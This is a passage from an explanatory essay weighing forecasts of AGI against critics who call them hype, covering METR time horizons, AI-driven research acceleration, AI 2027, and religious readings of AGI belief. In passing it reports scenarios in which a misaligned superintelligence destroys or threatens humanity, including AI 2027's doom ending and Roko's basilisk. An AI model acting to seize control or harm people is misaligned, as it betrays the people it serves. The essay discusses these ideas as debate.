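Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows a particular project may finish up to ten times faster. This difference in speed may account for most of the gap at 50% success. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon somewhat under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But the difference in speed cannot account for a gap of 30 or 40 times at 80% success. Agents at work apparently fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length,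 and Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

Exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in under seven doublings, or about two years at METR's current rate. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If this continues, researchers who expect AGI soon cannot treat the gap as a fixed delay. However, five months is a short period, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different kinds of task as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates the models' progress.

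Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of its four measures, but all three focused mostly on those fields, and it cautioned that other work may not have seen the same gains. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

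Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, replies more broadly that sceptics have often named something AI could not do, only for a model to do it soon afterwards. This is a good reason to distrust any particular claim that AI will never manage a task, but it does not show how long AI will take to manage open-ended work, which anyone predicting a date for AGI needs to know.

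### AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers who expect AGI soon think that once AI is good enough at AI research, it will solve the remaining problems itself, so it does not have to master every kind of work first. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains this process, known as recursive self-improvement. A lab hands part of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

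Small changes in the pace of doubling make a large difference. Suppose that time horizons double in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on, and their total never exceeds 36 months, however many there are. On paper, the horizon becomes infinite within three years. Chip shortages and the time needed to run experiments would prevent that, but the calculation explains why researchers who expect AGI soon also expect sudden change once the loop starts. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, progress gradually slows.

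October 2026 figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* show that AI agents have become better research assistants. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

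OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. The staff clearly find the agents valuable, though the trades were hypothetical.

It is harder to show that this work produces better models faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate progress from activity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher somewhat more than twice as productive. His estimate is much lower than eightfold because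 extra code adds less value when other things limit the work.

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez says METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence.

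Sceptics of the loop can also cite iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. The specialists who work on basic training had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed they were still a better judge than the agent of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. The most important unknown for the loop is whether AI can learn to choose good experiments or will only carry them out faster.

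### Users who changed their minds

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and that coding agents had been little help on his latest project because it differed too much from the code they were trained on. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A month later he said he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% agent coding in December, and called this the biggest change to how he worked in two decades.

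Other experienced programmers noticed the change at about the same time. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the November 2025 models an inflection point because small improvements had suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. Karpathy's testimony has particular weight because he had publicly criticised the industry's optimism and later changed his mind about agents. He did not, however, announce that AGI was closer. An engineer can have agents write most of their code and still think the agents lack what general intelligence requires.

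Users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards estimated it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, before the models that changed Karpathy's mind, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do now. But it is still a good reason to trust measured results over impressions, including those of experts.

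### How "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" arrive at dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the scaling trend to forecast when AGI would arrive in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about the same amount. Together they made the labs' effective computing power about ten times greater each year, or 10,000 times greater over four years.

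Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever secondary school pupil. He expected a similar increase in effective computing power to produce another jump of that size by 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which includes letting chatbots use tools and work through long problems. He concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He argued that many copies of such a system could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

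The argument relies heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren. Effective computing power can be measured, but the step from a clever pupil to an AI researcher is an analogy. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that his trend has a limit, since spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. If AGI did not arrive by around 2030, he expected progress to slow considerably.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that relies more on the feedback loop. In early 2026, AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50% faster at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster than without AI, because choosing experiments and running them on limited hardware still take time. By September an AI that surpasses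 human researchers makes progress about 50 times faster than without AI, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, AI destroys humanity, and in the other, the company slows down to make its systems safer.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a plausible course of events, though some of its authors expected it to take longer. The scenario is based partly on time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and assumes that each doubling comes faster than the last. By Naam's account, its fast version had models completing months-long software tasks by now, while METR has measured 27 hours. The authors have since moved their dates later and then earlier again. In November 2026 Kokotajlo concluded that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly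 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Other people accept most of the same premises and give later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns against treating the fastest scenario as the expected one. In February 2026 Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It predicts that AI will be doing 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but agrees that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

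## The case made by critics who see hype

Critics who call the expectation of AGI hype make at least three different arguments. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks think today's methods lack abilities that general intelligence needs. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think AGI is an empty idea that mainly helps the companies promising it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only after decades. The second and third arguments conflict, because AI could not matter that much if it were just the word-predicting program that Bender and Hanna describe.

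### Abilities that language models may lack

Marcus has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks, which learn from examples, need help from symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. In March 2022 he published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Models then improved enormously, and Marcus now says companies achieved this partly by taking his advice. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) covers a November interview in which he said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional software while letting the public believe they only make the models bigger. He attributes this to pride and to fundraising, because investors like a simple story.

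A model on its own only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, to read each of its requests, open the file or run the program, and pass the result back. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its coding assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop of requests and actions.

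Counting lines doesn't show where the ability comes from. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, points out that the rule-based programs of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge in their rules. A harness manages permissions, tools and memory, while the knowledge is in the model. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games support Marcus's argument a little more, since its score depended heavily on the set-up around it. However, the better set-up gave Astra a memory but no rules about the games.

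In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the model's release, Marcus called it impressive and found one detail "extraordinarily vindicating". While playing a game, Astra writes itself a compact symbolic description of it, including details such as the current level and the lengths of the moving parts, and works from that. Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models of this kind for nearly a decade. However, believers in scaling can cite the same result as support, because Astra apparently wrote the symbols itself. Marcus added that outsiders know little about how the system works.

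Marcus thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, so the absence of AGI by the end of 2027 would fit both forecasts. The ten-point list Marcus used to judge Astra is a better test, because it comes from a bet with a deadline. The list, in Marcus and Brundage (2024), *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, also includes writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do most of the list by the end of 2027, Marcus will have been wrong about how much current systems lack.

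LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, left Meta after 12 years to start AMI, a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves by observing it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols but will not lead to real intelligence. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his supporting calculation. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) at roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data.

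The comparison between visual data and text is weaker than it looks. Vision changes little from one second to the next, while a page of text condenses a great deal of human thought. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary intelligence. Neither objection refutes LeCun's broader point that people learn from acting in a physical world. If a system built on a language model could handle unfamiliar physical tasks as well as a child, that would be strong evidence against him. LeCun also has a financial interest in the alternative, backed by about $1 billion of investors' money, which deserves the same suspicion as an OpenAI engineer's shares.

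Brooks, a roboticist, co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. Since 2018 he has published dated predictions, many phrased as "no earlier than", and publicly graded them. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could find its way around almost any American home. He dismisses videos of humanoid robots in wide, tidy rooms as "humanoid theater". He doesn't expect a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog until at least 2048, or one that understands people the way a six-year-old does until at least 2050.

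Anyone can check these predictions, although Brooks scores them himself. He sometimes claims accuracy when a product has arrived in a weaker form than its makers promised, as he does with Waymo's taxis because people still intervene remotely. Elsewhere he loosens his wording in his opponents' favour. A larger problem is that most of his tests require a body, while most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work, so a company could automate every desk job in the world without disproving his predictions about dogs and staircases.

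People who expect AGI soon often accept much of the list of missing abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. He still moved his forecast closer in October. So the two sides differ mostly over how long the gaps will take to close. Brooks says in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. The labs expect AI to do much of that research itself, and if they are right, Brooks's figure applies only to research done by people.

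### An undefined goal

LeCun also objects to the goal of AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors argue that human intelligence is not general. They write that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people don't notice everything else they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other humans, since an ordinary computer program beats him easily.

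Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it is also true of every machine, and the objection doesn't apply to the way many people use "AGI", which is to mean a system with abilities as broad as ours.

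They propose replacing it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. The definition shares a problem with the one in OpenAI's charter, because somebody still has to decide what counts as important. It is also more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, so LeCun clearly thinks very powerful AI is possible.

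Hanna and Bender object to the goal of building AGI on political grounds, in the 2025 essay discussed earlier and in their book *The AI Con*. They argue that talk of AGI makes a program that is good at one thing, predicting words, look fit for important work in society. Their best example is a remark by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that we shouldn't worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. The emissions are happening now, but the solution depends on a machine that doesn't exist and may never be built.

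Hanna and Bender also call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". If a superintelligence is about to bring abundance, wages and public services may seem hardly worth defending. The investor Marc Andreessen has predicted that AI will "crash wages" while the cost of goods falls towards zero, and Sam Altman has imagined everyone receiving a share of AI's computing power instead of a basic income. Hanna and Bender advise readers who hear someone promise or threaten AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up, and whether the speaker helped cause them.

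Other academics share the complaint about vagueness. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites many works in which researchers dispute the motives behind AGI claims, their scientific standing, and even the concepts of intelligence and generality behind the term.

### How "deep hype" works

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* why vagueness might help people raise money. Ordinary hype is about a product or a breakthrough. Excitement rises, the product ships or fails to ship, and disappointment often follows. He defines deep hype as a long-term pattern of overpromising in which the promise is to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it in the present.

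The promise of AGI persists because nobody agrees what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come or how it will make money. A company that promises a better insulin has little room to recover if the drug fails, whereas a company that promises AGI can change the application, the date or the definition. Backers can also hope for different things from AGI, such as cures for diseases, military advantage or enormous profits.

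People still need something to picture, and what he calls "sociotechnical fictions" provide it. These are scenarios, metaphors and technical documents that describe a machine nobody has built as though it were on its way. Readers don't treat them as fiction because scientists and engineers produce them, and they are much easier to produce than facts. Venture capitalists, whose business is betting on technologies that don't exist yet, then invest. Their money pays for visible progress and publicity, which make the fiction more believable and attract the next investor.

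He argues that promoters describe AGI as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant or uncertain when asked for results. He lists their dates side by side. In September 2024 Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and a month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

The theory fits much of what executives say. Hassabis, for one, has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. However, Belsunces Gonçalves studied published statements, which can show how people make promises but not why investors believed them, and investors may have been looking at sales.

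His description of an "ever-receding technological horizon" also fits 2026 badly, because a receding horizon stays the same distance away. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years off in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and at 2028 or 2029 in October, so his estimate of the time remaining has shrunk much faster than time has passed. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who is also on the list, gave even odds of AGI by 2028 back in 2011, well before the present funding boom. These dates are near enough that outsiders will soon be able to check them. The deep hype theory predicts that if 2029 passes without AGI, the companies will move the date or the definition and investors will keep funding them. If investors left instead, or if AGI arrived on schedule, the theory would have failed in its main case.

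Belsunces Gonçalves treats the labs' own evidence as part of how the hype works. In his view, the success of ChatGPT and the 2020 paper on scaling laws blurred the line between fiction and fact. Someone who expects AGI soon would reply that OpenAI predicted larger models would do better, built them and was right, and that forecasts earn credibility this way.

### Whether any advance could refute the political criticism

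If a lab released a system tomorrow that met the strict definition in the LEAP survey, beating the best professionals at nearly all desk work for a reasonable price, Hanna and Bender could still object that a private company had written the definition. They could also object that a few investors would take the profits and that governments had neglected public services while waiting for it. No benchmark result could refute their concern about power, which would if anything become more urgent.

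This argument holds equally well whether or not AGI is near. That is a strength in a political argument, since people can oppose the owner of a power station without doubting that it generates electricity, and better turbines would not weaken their case. But it also means the argument provides no evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

Hanna and Bender also make a forecast when they write that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the term has no precise meaning, because nobody can say how far off an undefined thing is. They could avoid the problem by claiming that no machine capable of justifying the promises is close. That claim could be false, and defending it takes the kind of evidence that Marcus, LeCun and Brooks offer.

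Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes much of the American left for skipping this step. Writers such as Cory Doctorow call a language model a word-guessing program and treat questions about what it can do, now or later, as settled. But describing what a model outputs sets no obvious limit on what it can do. For example, a program that reliably predicts the next line of a correct proof has to get the proof right.

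In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal accuses Bender and Hanna of letting moral outrage colour their judgement of whether AI is useful. His example is Bender's suggestion that the writer Robert Wright ask a librarian, not a chatbot, for a first account of why Rome fell. Osita Nwanevu replied that what happens inside a model matters in practice because it affects whether AI can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors, and therefore how many jobs it threatens. Singal thinks the economic effect depends on whether AI does the work competently. Nwanevu's argument has the advantage of being testable, since employers who replace professionals with AI should regret it if models cannot really reason.

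### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its future

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the labs were gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. The British magazine Prospect argued in October that journalists had barely asked where such claims come from and had assumed that people who make the technology "surely know best". The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight responded only with a stunned "Wow" when Hinton said on the programme that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable.

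Bender made much the same point about "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage, saying that reporters treat insiders as authorities, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and put critics in a "sceptics box" if they mention them at all. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that governments will write rules for a "future fantasy" and neglect the technology and companies that already exist.

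Prospect is right that the two kinds of knowledge differ. A researcher at Anthropic knows how the company trains its models, and may know what the next one can do. This helps in predicting when a model will pass a test. But estimating the risk of human extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies behave, and the researcher knows no more about that than many outsiders do. Unequal access to new models makes the imbalance worse. Marcus complains that enthusiasts saw Astra early and sceptics did not, so the first verdicts came from people inclined to be impressed.

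Journalists also treat AI builders who aren't worried as authorities on extinction risk, though. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published by Fortune in October 2026, introduced LeCun as an AI "godfather" and reported that he called Amodei "deluded". If building AI doesn't qualify Hubinger to estimate the risk of extinction, it doesn't qualify LeCun to dismiss that risk either.

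### A powerful technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor made a different case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, rather than like a new species with plans of its own. They argue that people decide how to use such technologies, and that learning to use them well takes far longer than inventing them.

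One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that Epic, an American medical records company, sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have been through this have good reason to adopt the next tool slowly, even if it scores well in tests.

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics, and that they expect the effects "over a period of decades, not months or years". Their thesis is about what happens after a capability exists, so how well a new model performs is not evidence for or against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood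 it. They argue that no level of ability brings sudden effects by itself, so AGI would not be a turning point.

The word "normal" has annoyed people on both sides. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, remarked that something on the scale of electricity seems pretty abnormal. Watters (2026), a critic of technology in schools, rejects the label from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She notes how far it is, rhetorically, from the title of the pair's 2024 bestseller, *AI Snake Oil*. For someone who wants schools to be free to refuse AI, a comparison with electricity concedes too much.

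Usage figures fit the thesis so far. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey of workers in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. But low early numbers are weak evidence, because technologies that spread quickly also start with few users. The column also acknowledges that AI has already transformed software, the industry that makes it.

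In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November to announce a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. They place lab leaders who expect a century of progress in a few years high on power and low on obstacles. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the only protection is to slow the technology down, in the same quadrant. People who defend existing professions and institutions tend to score low on power and high on obstacles. The missing quadrant is the one for people who take both seriously, and the three researchers say few do.

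Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds drugs. They agree with the sceptic that slow trials are an obstacle, then ask whether trials could safely be made faster. This goes further than the 2025 essay, which mainly explained why change would be slow. They also now put self-improving AI first on their research agenda and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly.

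These critics see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the exercise with better models. Their position would be hard to defend if reviewers began to accept such papers, or if AI transformed medicine or law within a few years.

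oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people, the author included, would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. The believers' better reply is that a superintelligence would remove the obstacles itself.

They can also point out that AI faces the fewest obstacles inside the labs. OpenAI can use its own coding agents without waiting for a regulator to approve them or a hospital to retrain its staff. The speed-up METR estimated was at one of these labs, Anthropic. AI could therefore meet any definition of AGI within a few years while courts and hospitals went on much as before.

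## The comparison of AGI belief with religion

Critics who call AGI forecasts hype often point to financial motives. Others, many of them scholars of religion, argue that people in the industry believe in AGI much as some Christians believe in the Second Coming. This comparison can be about words, groups or ideas. An engineer who talks of "building God" is using religious language. People who live together, share a mission and accuse one another of betraying it resemble a congregation, even if they use no religious language. A theory in which superintelligence abolishes death, or kills everyone, resembles a religious story of salvation or apocalypse, even if it is written in equations. Any of these can occur without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

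### Noble's history of technology and Christianity

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced the connection between technology and religion back about a thousand years. In the early Middle Ages, Christians saw practical crafts as, at best, a comfort for fallen humanity. Then monks and theologians began to see them as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, while Benedictine monasteries filled with watermills, clocks and metal forges. Noble followed this hope through Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI.

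Scialabba's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* explains that Noble meant "literally and historically", not as an analogy, that Christianity and modern technology developed together and that religious belief still runs through technological work. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* describes Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", in which leading figures in the field pursue a disembodied, godlike intelligence as a step towards personal immortality. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, imagined a civilisation that spreads outward from the sun and turns lifeless matter into mind.

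David Noble's evidence is stronger for space flight than for AI. American astronauts professed Christian belief, carried Bibles, wine and wafers, and read scripture on the way to the moon. Religious-sounding remarks by computer scientists are harder to interpret. *Of God and the Machine*, Scialabba's 1998 review in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Noble presents Alan Turing as affirming that the makers of thinking machines would be providing homes for souls that God creates. But in the 1950 paper that contains the remark, Turing was answering a religious objection to thinking machines on its own terms, and he added that theological arguments did not much impress him. Scialabba also finds that Noble sometimes strains to fit his material into one grand pattern.

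Some people today fit Noble's literal claim. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon Transhumanist, told the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein that he sees the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological "singularity" as the same thing. Most people at the frontier labs don't believe this, so a comparison that includes them needs a basis other than Christian faith.

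### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) offers a comparison that applies to atheists. Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular science books, above all those of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Nearly all the books' writers reject the God of the Bible. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the story in these books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation.

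| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| What ends it | God, soon and by a fixed plan | Exponential technological progress, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A heavenly kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of vastly intelligent machines |
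| What people become | Beings with glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied, or "uploaded", into machines |
| The dead | They rise again | They return as simulations |

Kurzweil forecasts a singularity, a turning point when machine intelligence very rapidly overtakes human intelligence. He bases this on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially and that the improvement of computer chips is one example. He describes his work as a "spiritual quest" and writes that the world needs a new religion.

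To support his claim that these authors inherited the story, Geraci compares them with writers on robots in Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals to welcome early industrial robots into factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Popular books on Japanese robotics mention such connections without forecasting the end of biological life. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's account leaves out race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson (2019) call this criticism powerful in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*.

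Geraci found much less of this religion in laboratories than in books. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many researchers told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many older staff had read Moravec's *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that robotics research mostly does not and cannot depend on such promises. He also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through the website robots.net, and 30% had read at least one of the books. But most contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought machines equal to the human brain were centuries away at the earliest.

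He argues that the promises still brought the field money and prestige, because themes of salvation gave the books cultural authority with officials and donors. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on that research. William Sims Bainbridge, who directed a programme at the National Science Foundation, helped found a group devoted to uploading minds. Google helped pay for Kurzweil's Singularity University, which opened on a NASA site and drew more than 1,200 applications for 40 places on its first graduate programme. However, the law funded nanotechnology rather than AI, and a government can fund research into smaller, faster electronics without believing that technology will make people immortal.

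Much of the present case for AGI fits only part of Geraci's pattern. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 because of METR's time-horizon chart does expect imminent, sweeping change, as in the pattern. But the chart doesn't involve dissatisfaction with human bodies, mind uploading or the return of the dead.

### Yudkowsky's writings and Levandowski's church

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong in 2009, has predicted both salvation and doom. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes him writing in 2000 that the singularity is good and "that we should help make it happen". He now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die.

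*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares AGI forecasts with millenarian stories, which foretell an imminent and total transformation of the world. Most of these stories share six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of trials, near destruction, intervention by a higher power, and paradise. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence (one that does not share human values) threatens everyone, and a few researchers save humanity by solving the alignment problem.

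The stages suit the hopeful version better than Yudkowsky's warning, which ends in extinction with nobody saved. They are also broad enough to fit events that have nothing to do with religion. Thelot's own example of a secular intervention is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid.

Epstein finds a closer match to hell in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on the LessWrong forum. In it, a future superintelligence could have done more good if it had existed sooner, so it tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said it had psychologically harmed some readers. Epstein calls this a larger and more influential belief community than any AI church, but gives no count of believers. The ban shows that the idea frightened people, but they could have been frightened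 without believing it.

Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. He told the US tax authorities that it would promote the "worship of a Godhead" based on AI. In 2017 he asked *Wired* what else people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he said he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he announced its return and said a "couple thousand people" had joined him. Even if that figure is right, the group is tiny, and nothing suggests that the frontier labs recruit from it.

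### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they believe drive the race to AGI:

- transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan;
- extropianism, a 1990s community that discussed AI, uploading and life on other planets;
- singularitarianism, the belief that people should help bring about the singularity;
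- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology;
- rationalism, the effort to reason better that grew up around LessWrong;
- effective altruism, which applies similar reasoning to charity and ethics;
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Torres and Gebru see a shared history in the bundle, including attitudes they trace to eugenics, and a shared goal of people using AI to re-engineer themselves and settle the universe. Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" that promises immortality, an end to suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens". For Torres, people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to destroy humanity belong to the same camp and disagree about how the world will end.

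Some of the links are easy to document. Ben Goertzel, who is credited with introducing the term AGI, is a cosmist who wrote that merging with technology would fulfil most of the promises of religions. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders and early backers included many people with ties to effective altruism, and Torres calls the company "essentially an EA company".

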